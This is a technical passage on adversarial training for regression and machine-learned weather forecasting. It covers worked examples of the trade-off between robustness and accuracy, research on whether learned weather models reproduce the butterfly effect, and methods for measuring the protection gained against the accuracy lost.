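Suppose the outcome is $y = x + \text{noise}$, where the single input $x$ and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, respectively. The model forecasts $wx$. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds $w = 1$, and the clean mean squared error is the variance of the noise, 0.25.

For any other weight, the clean mean squared error is $s^2 = (1-w)^2 + 0.25$. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.798 times its standard deviation, $s$, so the average worst-case squared error is

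$$s^2 + 2\epsilon w\,(0.798\,s) + \epsilon^2w^2.$$

With ε = 0.3 and $w = 1$, the worst-case error is 0.25 + 0.239 + 0.09 = 0.579. Its minimum is 0.271 + 0.213 + 0.066 = 0.550, at a weight of about 0.855. Adversarial training therefore lowers the worst-case error by 5% and raises the clean error by 8%. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) solves the problem for any number of independent normal inputs. With unlimited data, every weight shrinks by the same factor, and the paper's formula also gives 0.855 here.

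| Budget ε | Weight after training | Clean error | Worst-case error with ordinary training | Worst-case error with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.252 | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| 0.3 | 0.855 | 0.271 | 0.579 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.323 | 0.899 | 0.787 |
| 1.0 | 0.175 | 0.931 | 2.048 | 1.231 |

At a budget of about 1.12 or more, the best weight is zero, so the model forecasts the long-run average whatever its input. Ribeiro and colleagues give a formula for computing this threshold from the training data.

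The 8% rise in clean error is an average over all inputs, and most of it comes from unusual ones. The error does not rise at $x = 0$. At $x = 3$, three standard deviations above the mean, the model forecasts 2.57 instead of 3, about 14% too low, and the expected squared error rises by 75%, from 0.25 to 0.44. A weather service that issued a warning whenever the forecast exceeded 3 would issue only about a sixth as many warnings as before. An engineer who checked only the average error could easily miss this, so errors on extreme cases are worth measuring separately.

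Dividing every forecast by 0.855 would remove the bias, but it would also restore the weight to 1 and make the model as vulnerable as it was originally.

### The role of noise and of what the attacker knows

The shrinkage in this example depends on the noise. If its standard deviation doubles to 1, the same budget reduces the weight to 0.73 instead of 0.855. Without noise, the weight stays at exactly 1 for any budget below about 0.8. Forecasts further ahead usually have larger errors, so a fixed budget should flatten them more.

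The noise matters because the worst-case formula assumes that the attacker knows the outcome and always pushes the forecast away from it, which no real attacker can do. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* instead assumes an attacker who does not know the outcome. If this attacker knows $x$ and the true relationship but not the noise, the ordinary model's worst-case error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, and the adversarially trained model's is about 0.40. The adversarially trained model is worse even under attack because its forecasts are already too low when $x$ is high, and the attacker can lower them further. It is slightly better at resisting an attacker who wants a particular false forecast, since the largest possible shift falls from 0.30 to 0.26.

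A model with only one input can become less sensitive only by ignoring part of a real signal. With several inputs, training can reduce sensitivity without reducing accuracy. Suppose four identical sensors report $x$ and the model relies on just one of them. Putting a weight of 0.25 on each sensor gives the same clean forecast but halves $\|w\|_2$ from 1 to 0.5, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can shift the forecast only half as far. An attacker who can move all four sensors by the full ε can still shift the forecast by ε, because $\|w\|_1$ is still 1.

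In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of making many small parameter updates, and proves that adversarial training of a linear model is roughly equivalent to ridge regression with a penalty that changes during training. The penalty's strength depends on the ratio of the weights to the error. In the worked example it settles at about 0.17, which gives a weight of 1/1.17, or 0.855. Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights, even with noiseless data, so an engineer may have to tune the learning rate more carefully than in ordinary training.

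### From linear models to networks

A neural network's slopes vary from one input to another. For a small enough alteration, though, the network behaves like a linear model whose weights are its slopes at that input, so

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\big(y-f(x+\delta)\big)^2\approx\big(|y-f(x)|+\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\big)^2.$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of slopes, and the star denotes the matching measure of their size, which is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of absolute slopes for an ℓ∞ budget. Adversarial training therefore acts approximately as a penalty on steep slopes at the training inputs.

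*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives this kind of penalty for any loss. It contrasts this with adding random noise to the inputs, which penalises the curvature of the loss instead of its slope. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) notes that for a given ε the ℓ∞ budget smooths the most, because the sum of absolute slopes is never smaller than their ℓ2 norm.

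The consistency penalty, which compares the altered forecast with the clean one, becomes approximately $\beta\epsilon^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_*^2$. It does not depend on the outcome, so noisier outcomes do not strengthen it, but it still flattens real responses. In the worked example, a β of about 1.9 reduces the weight to the same 0.855.

Experiments on image classifiers support the approximation. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), networks trained with a gradient penalty closely matched networks trained on adversarial examples. Training on one-step attacks also gave results similar to training on multi-step attacks, which suggests that slopes account for much of the vulnerability.

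A global weather model has many outputs, each with a slope for every input, and the Jacobian is the table of all these slopes. Its largest singular value is the largest factor by which the model can amplify a small change to the input, with both the change and its effect measured in the ℓ2 norm. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that one form of PGD training is equivalent to penalising this largest amplification at the training inputs. In their experiments on image classifiers, the attacks mostly followed the directions that the network amplified most. Adversarial training reduced the singular values and made the networks much closer to linear around the data.

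The approximation ignores curvature. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) derives the gradient penalty by assuming that the curvature term is negligible, but in forecasting it often is not. Suppose a model forecasts almost no rain up to 90% humidity and 20 mm just above it. At 89%, the slope and the gradient penalty are both close to zero, but raising the humidity by two points adds about 20 mm of rain. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, are exactly linear only until an alteration switches a unit on or off.

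Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that single-step training can cause, is an extreme failure of the same approximation. A small gradient penalty therefore does not show that a model can withstand perturbations as large as the budget allows.

### What happens to the features

A network's output can be smooth even if some of its layers are not, because a later layer can suppress a change that an earlier one amplified. Researchers have measured both the overall slope of trained networks and how much their features move, mostly in image classifiers.

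In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) estimated the steepest change in output within the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it fell from 426 with ordinary training to 26 with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 43.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.5%. TRADES, the consistency penalty for classifiers, reduced the steepest change further, to 13, yet its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.5%. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on how the training smooths the model as well as on how much.

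Engineers can also make a network smoother by limiting how much each layer amplifies changes in its input. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives an upper bound on the amplification of the whole network. Roth and colleagues point out that this bound can be very loose because it covers inputs that never occur, whereas adversarial training acts mainly around the data. Still, a network with a low bound can be as accurate as one with a high bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two small CIFAR-10 networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, both of which have a clean accuracy of 45%. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack, but it gave the correct class a lower probability on clean images.

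In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 45 of them on single-step attacks of three types and five strengths. Using a three-dimensional map of the next-to-last layer, they measured how far an attack moved an image's features, relative to the typical distance between the features of two clean images. The average movement was never larger in the defended networks than in the undefended ones.

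| Training | Movement of features under the strongest FGSM attack | Loss of accuracy under that attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.414 | 86 points |
| On "ℓ∞" attacks | 0.300 | 72 points |
| On FGSM attacks | 0.206 | 33 points |

Ismalej and colleagues report that feature stability and accuracy under attack can rank the same defences in opposite orders. This happens when each network is tested on the attack it was trained on, and those attacks differ in strength. Their "ℓ∞" attack moves only the pixel with the steepest slope by the full ε, while FGSM moves every pixel by that amount. At one setting, an undefended network lost 23 points of accuracy to FGSM and 5.5 to the "ℓ∞" attack. When all the networks are tested on FGSM, as in the table, both measures rank the defences in the same order. The size of the improvement still depends on the measure, as "ℓ∞" training reduced the movement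 of the features by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%. Feature distances can help an engineer diagnose a defence, but they cannot replace measuring the error under attack.

The raw size of the features is even less informative. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024) found that label smoothing and two methods of mixing images also shrink the features of image classifiers, though none of these is adversarial training. Halving all of a network's final features and doubling the weights applied to them also leaves its output unchanged.

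This freedom to rescale creates a loophole in latent adversarial training, which alters features instead of inputs. If the last layer forecasts $v\cdot h(x)$ from features $h(x)$, the worst squared error within a feature budget $\epsilon$ is $(|y - v\cdot h(x)| + \epsilon\|v\|_2)^2$. The network can reduce this error by making its features larger and $v$ smaller, without changing how its forecasts respond to the inputs. Normalising the features or setting the budget relative to their size can close the loophole.

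Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the problem by using kernel regression, in which a fixed formula turns inputs into features. They show that the worst error under an alteration of the features has an exact formula like the linear one, so training needs no search for the worst alteration. This error is also at least as large as the worst error under the corresponding alterations of the input, so keeping it small guarantees that the input error is small too.

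### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is inherent in the task or a fault of current training methods. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it can be inherent, and construct a classification task to prove it. One input matches the correct label 95% of the time. Many others each lean very slightly towards the label, but with much larger noise. With 10,000 of these weak inputs, their average identifies the label more than 99% of the time, even when each has a lean of only 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

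An attacker who can move every input by 0.06 can make all the weak inputs tend to indicate the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy then has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong input gets 95% with or without the attack. More data cannot remove this trade-off, because the most accurate method depends on evidence that the attacker can reverse. A weather model that combines faint signals from many grid points could face the same trade-off.

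Another explanation for the lost accuracy is that the model is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Nakkiran's proposal that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one, so a limited model has to give up either robustness or accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues doubt that this explains the results for large networks, which can fit even random labels.

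They show instead that limited data can cause the loss of accuracy, even with no noise and with the correct outcome for every altered example. Suppose the outcome equals the first of two inputs, but neither input varied in the training data. Many sets of weights fit those data, and a method that chooses the smallest weights sets both to zero. If training then includes one correct example in which both inputs and the outcome rise by 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong. If the inputs have variances of 1 and 9, the mean squared error on unaltered data rises from 1 to 2.5.

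Raghunathan and colleagues also fit a smooth curve to a staircase-shaped relationship. With a few ordinary examples, the curve is a straight line that follows the overall rise. Training on altered examples forces the curve to follow the flat steps where data are plentiful, but it then has large errors in the tails. Their theory predicts no loss of accuracy if the examples cover every direction in which the inputs can vary. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled data.

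Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that real image classes do not overlap. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the gap between classes is at least twice the budget, some smooth classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but the task built by Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition.

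On this view, adversarially trained networks lose accuracy because they generalise poorly to new images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 99.8% on its clean training images and 83.5% on new ones, a drop of about 16 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, accuracy improved on both clean and attacked images in most of their tests on photographs of house numbers.

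The proof for classifiers doesn't carry over to forecasting. A classifier's output can stay constant within each class and change only in the empty space between classes. Temperatures and loads take a continuous range of values, with no empty space where the forecast could safely change. If the outcome rises by one unit for each unit of input, an accurate model must respond to a false rise in the input as it would to a real one. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, the true response to a small change can be much larger.

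Theory for regression supports this. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, give the lowest attacked error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor, as

$$\epsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of inputs and $\beta$ now measures the smoothness of the true relationship. They measure this error against the predictable part of the outcome. More data reduces the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

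A model that had perfectly learned a true relationship with bounded slopes would also have an attacked error of order ε², so the first term does not prove that robustness must reduce clean accuracy. Any trade-off between the two lies in the constant factor, which depends on how steep the relationship is, how much noise there is and what the attacker knows. Javanmard and colleagues calculate the trade-off exactly for linear regression and find that it remains with unlimited data, but they assume an attacker who knows the outcome. The theory therefore gives no single figure for how much accuracy a forecaster must lose.

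### When the same smoothing lowers clean error

The smoothing can improve clean forecasts when training data are scarce. A model with many weights and few examples fits some of the noise in its training outcomes, and shrinking the weights reduces the resulting error. Suppose ordinary least squares estimates 24 weights on independent inputs, with the same noise and total signal as in the worked example. Multiplying all the estimates by 0.855 lowers the expected clean error if there are fewer than about 100 training examples. With more examples, the shrinkage adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing noise.

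Javanmard and colleagues find the same pattern for adversarial training itself. When there are fewer examples than weights, a small or moderate budget lowers the clean error. With ten examples per weight, the benefit almost disappears, and larger budgets raise the error quickly. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar reversal in image classifiers, most clearly on handwritten digits. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) offers a general account in which a model can become more robust without losing accuracy if its clean error is above a certain threshold. A conflict may arise only when the model is already close to the best possible clean error.

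The best budget for accuracy therefore shrinks as data accumulate. Ribeiro and colleagues, in their 2025 work on kernels, reduce it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. The method then works about as well on clean data as ridge regression with a carefully tuned penalty, and it doesn't need an estimate of the noise. But an attacker's budget does not shrink when the defender collects more data, so a defence that doesn't reduce accuracy with two years of readings may reduce it with twenty.

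A very small budget may do nothing to stop the model from fitting noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, every budget below a certain threshold gives the same solution, the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly.

Fitting the training data exactly can be harmless on clean inputs but still leave a model vulnerable to attack. Peng and Yang show that an attacker can move an input towards whichever nearby training example had the largest random error, and the model then reproduces that error. The largest error is typically less than one standard deviation when one training example is within reach, and about 2.7 standard deviations when 100 are. More data can therefore make such a model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Smoothing strong enough to prevent an exact fit removes this weakness,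 and the model loses only a response to noise.

Smoothing can also help when live inputs are noisier than the training inputs. In the worked example, suppose that after training a cheaper sensor adds independent random error to $x$. If that error has a standard deviation above about 0.28, the model with weight 0.855 forecasts better than the model with weight 1, even without an attack. If the training data had contained the same sensor error, ordinary training would already have produced a smaller weight, and further smoothing would only have added bias.

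## When small changes in the input ought to change the forecast

Adversarial training pairs each altered input with the outcome that followed the original one. This is reasonable for photographs, because changing a few pixels does not change what the picture shows. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) gives the example of a printed T-shirt that interferes with a driverless car's detection of people. Engineers can add pictures of people wearing the T-shirt to the training data, correctly labelled "person". An altered weather state is harder to label, because different weather might have followed if the atmosphere had really been in that state.

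### One reading, two possible atmospheres

Suppose a pressure reading is 0.01 units higher than the surrounding data suggest. The forecast should change if the reading is true, because the atmosphere is slightly different, but not if someone has tampered with the reading, even though the model receives the same number in both cases.

Suppose that real differences in the input double at each forecast step, so that a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.01 × 2⁵, or 0.32, after five steps. If 1% of differences this size are due to tampering, the forecast should move by 0.32 in 99% of cases and not move in the rest. If tampering can't be distinguished from real differences, the response with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 0.99 × 0.32, or about 0.317, which is only 1% less than the best response without tampering.

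| Share of deviations that are tampering | Best change in the forecast | Mean squared error if the forecast moves by 0.32 | Mean squared error if it does not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.317 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.288 | 0.010 | 0.092 |
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 99% | 0.003 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

If tampering causes 1% of such deviations, a model that ignores them has 99 times the squared error of one that follows them. But adversarial training can alter every input in every batch, making tampering far more common in training than in operation. The model therefore learns to respond too weakly to true readings. An engineer could weight the attacked inputs by a realistic attack rate, but adversarial training would then barely change the model's response to such a deviation.

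Adversarial regularisation could still change the model's response to patterns that rarely occur in true readings. Suppose an attacker tampers with one forecast in 10,000 and always uses a pattern that occurs naturally once in a million forecasts. When the pattern appears, the chance of tampering is about 99%, and the best forecast moves by only 0.003. The training data contain few natural examples of such a pattern, so the model's response to it is largely a by-product of fitting other data. Suppressing that response should reduce accuracy only slightly. An attacker who imitates natural variation is much harder to defend against.

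The result also depends on how quickly differences grow. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) put the doubling time of uncertainty in operational weather forecasts at about a day. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the wind across an ensemble, so the wind differences themselves double in about two days, and five doublings take about ten days.

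In many other series, small deviations shrink over time. If a deviation of 0.01 in a city's electricity demand halves every hour as demand returns to its daily pattern, only 0.0003 remains after five hours, and ignoring the deviation barely reduces the accuracy of a forecast for that hour. Assuming that small input changes should leave the forecast unchanged therefore does least harm in series that return quickly to normal.

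### The case against adversarial training for weather

Mahendran and colleagues argue that the drawbacks of adversarial regularisation may outweigh its benefits in weather forecasting. They think smoothing the feature space tends to harm a model's performance, especially its confidence in its forecasts. They point out that small differences in the starting conditions can decide whether an extreme event happens. A model that gave the same forecast for two such starting states would be wrong about one of them.

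They would train on adversarial perturbations only to correct specific weaknesses, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the forecast that it shouldn't. They also suggest training on altered states close to the boundary between an extreme event and an ordinary one. This might help the model distinguish between the two, but it would take much more computing and could make other forecasts worse. They add that whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the model and the expected risk of an attack.

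Three authors wrote this white paper for Eviden, a technology company under contract to Destination Earth, an EU initiative that ECMWF helps to implement. Stephan Siemen and Mariana Clare of ECMWF reviewed it, as did Jan Ruhnke of Atos, Eviden's parent company. According to a disclaimer, the views are the authors' own, so the verdict is not ECMWF policy. The paper's passage on adversarial regularisation gives no measurements and cites no experiments. The mathematics of smoothing supports its claim that accuracy can suffer, but does not show how much accuracy a weather model would lose.

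A companion white paper, *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting* by Schmidt, Akila and colleagues (2026), explains that in medium- and long-range weather forecasting, small changes in the input often should cause large changes in the output. Engineers therefore can't always do what they do in many other uses of machine learning, which is to choose a radius around each input and improve the model until its output stays stable within it. Schmidt and colleagues put more emphasis on estimating uncertainty, and want robustness only as long as the model can still capture unstable weather.

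Imgrund and colleagues, who attacked GenCast but did not help build it, are also sceptical of adversarial training. They accept that it has worked in other fields, but doubt its value for weather forecasting because of its cost and its possible effect on forecasts. They did not test these doubts, and leave the question to meteorologists. In the meantime, they recommend that developers routinely test new models against attacks like theirs. They hope this will lead to models that can be attacked successfully only with larger alterations, which would be easier to detect.

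The objection that smoothing destroys a necessary sensitivity assumes that learned models have that sensitivity to begin with.

### How learned models respond to tiny differences

Meteorologists use "butterfly effect" in a stricter sense than the everyday one. In an ordinary chaotic system, small errors grow at a steady exponential rate. If they double every two days, halving the initial error always adds two days of useful forecasts, so sufficiently precise starting data would allow forecasts any length of time ahead. In the atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than larger ones, so each improvement in the starting data adds less time than the one before.

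In Selz and Craig's account, tiny differences first grow in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two nearly identical forecasts no longer match. The differences then spread outwards through gravity waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops, altering larger weather systems and, after about two weeks, even planet-wide patterns.

In their earlier study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig looked for this effect in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. They ran ensembles of forecasts from slightly different versions of the same analysis and tracked the variance of the wind about 9 km above the ground. For comparison, they did the same with ICON, a German physics-based model.

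| Size of the initial differences | Growth in wind variance over three days, Pangu-Weather | Growth in wind variance over three days, ICON |
|---|---|---|
| Today's estimated uncertainty | 2.3 times | about 4.4 times |
| One-thousandth of that | 3.1 times | on the order of 100,000 times |

At today's level of uncertainty in the starting conditions, Pangu-Weather and ICON broadly agree. Pangu-Weather lost some variance on the first day, but its growth rate was realistic after that, and its map of where the forecasts diverged correlated with ICON's at 0.56. When the starting differences were tiny, the correlation was about 0.05, and Pangu-Weather repeated its large-scale pattern of growth at a smaller amplitude.

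Selz and Craig (2026) tested six models, including Pangu-Weather and GenCast, and found no physically consistent butterfly effect in any of them. In several models, small differences in the input grew faster early on, but this growth came from numerical noise spread across the map instead of from areas of heavy rain. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, lost the fast growth entirely when the researchers ran them on a CPU instead of a GPU.

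Models that generate their own ensembles have related problems. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Their spread was realistic at scales of about 4,000 km or more. At about 400 km, three of the models had a realistic spread from the first forecast step, so there was no early growth to observe. The fourth, an ensemble version of NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's variance and did not catch up. These experiments and both of Selz and Craig's studies started their forecasts on 26 June 2021, when storms over North America were unusually strong.

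*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), confirms with many starting dates that the effect is missing and offers an explanation. The researchers used Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design, some on only the slow variables and some on all the variables, with data at three time intervals. The network trained on the most complete data reproduced a rapid, butterfly-like growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on slow variables at the longest interval. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse data let a network learn the average effect of fast processes without the rapid error growth those processes cause.

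They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks that forecast 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead in one step. Used on its own, the 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the one-hour network, small differences in the input grew more as they do in ICON, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of this loss may come from the error the one-hour network makes at each of the 24 steps it needs to cover a day. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible.

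These results weaken the argument that any loss of sensitivity must harm a forecast. A model can forecast large weather systems better by ignoring details too small and fast to predict. But ordinary training teaches a model to ignore them by reducing the error on real outcomes, so it tends to keep the sensitivity that makes forecasts more accurate, whereas adversarial training penalises sensitivity even where it is useful.

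Selz and Craig also cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate forecast errors only if uncertainty in the starting data fell to about a tenth of its present level, so its absence from learned models probably matters little on average for now. Learned models reproduce fairly well the response to differences in starting data of the size typical today, and this is the sensitivity worth protecting.

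Training against only small perturbations can still weaken a model's response to real changes in the input. Pangu-Weather amplified differences by almost the same factor whether they were of ordinary size or a thousand times smaller, so it behaved almost linearly over that range. If training halves such a model's response to tiny false changes in some direction, it also halves the response to ordinary true changes in that direction. The model could respond less to tiny changes while keeping its response to larger ones only if training made it less linear.

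### Storm tracks and random noise

Some researchers dispute that learned weather models are too insensitive. Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, reports that Pangu-Weather's track forecasts can be sensitive to starting conditions, citing Typhoon Khanun, which followed an unusual zigzag path in 2023. Zhu and An (2026), in *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?*, altered the position and strength of tropical cyclones in the same model and found that forecasts of both track and intensity were highly sensitive to these changes. However, changing a storm's central pressure by 1 to 3 hPa produced a meaningful spread of forecasts in the north-western Pacific but not in the Atlantic, where a physics-based model would normally produce one.

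Both reports are conference abstracts with few numbers. They do not necessarily conflict with the work on the butterfly effect, because a pressure change of 1 to 3 hPa is far larger than a thousandth of today's uncertainty. A storm's track can be sensitive to changes of that size even if tiny errors grow no faster than larger ones. The difference between the two oceans matters more for adversarial training, because if the model already responds too weakly to Atlantic storms, smoothing it equally everywhere would make those forecasts worse.

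Random noise has much less effect. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added independent noise to every variable at every grid point, scaled to a percentage of that variable's standard deviation, and ran 30 forecasts at each noise level. The predicted track stayed close to the real one with noise of up to 10%. It began to drift at 20%, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model underestimated the hurricane's intensity at every noise level, including zero.

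Noise of 10% is at least 40 times as large as the 0.25% limit in the attack on GenCast. The true ratio is probably much higher, because that limit is a share of the background error, which is smaller than a variable's full range of variation. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. When Lizerbram and colleagues replaced the starting state with random numbers, the model turned them into smooth, coherent weather maps within a few steps, which suggests that it strongly damps noise that varies randomly from one grid point to the next.

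Noise that shifted all values of a variable in the same direction did much more damage, and the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. But even the smallest of these shifts was 2% of the variable's mean, which for a temperature of 280 kelvin is 5.6 degrees across the whole planet. Inputs like these are far outside the training data, so the failure has little bearing on small, hidden alterations.

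### What the training should correct

A model can respond too weakly to most tiny changes and too strongly to a few crafted ones. The attack on GenCast produced false hurricane-strength winds within two days. By contrast, the tiny differences in ICON started with a variance a million times smaller than that of today's uncertainty. They grew roughly 100,000-fold in three days but remained smaller than the uncertainty in an ordinary analysis. GenCast's response to the attack therefore looks excessive. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the attackers searched for the most harmful pattern and Selz and Craig did not.

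Running the altered analysis through a physics-based model would be a better test. If the false hurricane appeared there too, the atmosphere itself would be that sensitive and GenCast's response would be correct. Otherwise, the response would be a fault that training should correct.

The singular vectors of a forecasting model are the small changes to its starting conditions that it amplifies most. ECMWF adds such patterns to the starting conditions of its physics-based ensemble to represent errors that could grow quickly. An attacker looks for similar changes to the input of a learned model. Adversarial training would suppress responses that forecasters need if the changes that the learned model amplifies most are also those that grow fastest in the atmosphere, but would remove a fault if they are not.

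The standard consistency penalty cannot distinguish these cases, because it penalises any movement of the forecast. A penalty that could do so would compare the movement with that of a physics-based model $F$:

$$\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\Big\|\big[f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big]-\big[F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big]\Big\|^2.$$

In the earlier example, the forecast should move by 0.32 when the input truly changes by 0.01. The standard penalty is lower for a model that moves its forecast by 0.10 than for one that moves it by 0.32. The revised penalty is lower for a move of 0.32 than for one of either 0.10 or 3. It follows the same principle as correcting adversarial regression by estimating a new outcome for each altered input.

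Computing $F$ would take many core-hours but might be possible. Selz and Craig (2023) used 2,900 core-hours for a 50-member, three-day ICON ensemble on a 20 km grid, or about 58 core-hours per forecast. At that rate, 10,000 altered states would take 580,000 core-hours. On a 2.5 km grid, which represents storm clouds much better, each forecast took about 260,000 core-hours. The most harmful alterations also change as the model learns, so a fixed set of physics-based forecasts would gradually become less useful.

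Even perfect training of this kind would leave the model open to attacks that exploit the atmosphere's own instability.

Nobody appears to have published a global weather model trained adversarially, with either kind of penalty. Arif and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Imgrund and colleagues mainly study attacks. The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is therefore unmeasured for global models, and the available measurements come from smaller forecasting models.

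## Measuring the protection gained and the accuracy lost

To judge what adversarial training has done to a forecasting model, an engineer needs four numbers: the clean and attacked errors of a model trained normally, and the same two errors for a model trained adversarially. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the two models' clean errors, and $A_0(\epsilon)$ and $A_1(\epsilon)$ their attacked errors at budget ε, then

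$$\text{accuracy lost}=\frac{C_1-C_0}{C_0},\qquad \text{protection gained}=\frac{A_0(\epsilon)-A_1(\epsilon)}{A_0(\epsilon)}.$$

Suppose adversarial regularisation raises a model's error on clean inputs from 2.0° to 2.1° and lowers its error under attack from 6° to 4°. The accuracy lost is 5% and the protection gained is 33%. These figures mean little if the regularised and unregularised models also differ in some other way, or if the attack used in the test was too weak.

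### Giving both models a fair chance

Both models should have the same design, training data and test data. Engineers usually split a series by time, so that every test reading comes after the training readings. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the first 60% of each series for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the last 20% for testing.

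They also tuned each method equally, trying up to 40 random combinations of settings per model and dataset. Tuning alone improves a model. If the choice of settings changes the error with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 40 random combinations will have an error about 4% lower than a typical one. An engineer who tuned only the adversarial training could mistake that 4% for a benefit of the attacks.

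The rule for choosing among the 40 combinations also affects the result. Windmann and colleagues chose the one with the lowest clean error, because an operator rarely knows in advance which fault will occur. But this rule favours the mildest adversarial training in the search, which tends to lose little accuracy and may also give little protection. Choosing by attacked error alone has the opposite bias. An engineer could instead limit the accuracy lost to, say, 3% and choose the combination with the lowest attacked error within that limit.

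A model defended by fine-tuning has also had more training than the original, so the proper comparison is with a copy of the original given the same number of extra updates on unaltered data.

Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Windmann and colleagues trained five model designs on four datasets with three seeds each. They divided each model's error under its most harmful sensor fault by its error on clean data. In 18 of the 20 combinations of design and dataset, this ratio varied by no more than 0.118 between seeds. On one of the datasets, adversarial training lowered the ratio by only 0.059 on average, so an engineer who tested one design with one seed could easily find that it raised the ratio instead.

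The comparison should also include a simple reference forecast. On power readings from a wind turbine, Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model used without further training, had a higher clean error than a forecast that repeated the last value. Making such a model more robust would be of little use to the turbine's operator.

### Testing at several budgets

A model trained for one budget can perform worse than an ordinary model at smaller budgets. In the earlier worked example, the outcome equals a single input plus noise, and adversarial training with ε = 0.3 reduces the model's weight from 1 to 0.855. The same formula gives the worst-case error of both models at other budgets.

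| Budget in the test | Ordinary model | Model trained at ε = 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.250 | 0.271 | +8% |
| 0.1 | 0.340 | 0.349 | +3% |
| 0.3 | 0.579 | 0.550 | −5% |
| 0.5 | 0.899 | 0.809 | −10% |
| 1.0 | 2.048 | 1.712 | −16% |

The adversarially trained model has the lower error only when the budget is above about 0.16. Testing only at 0.3, or only at 0 and 0.3, would not reveal this threshold.

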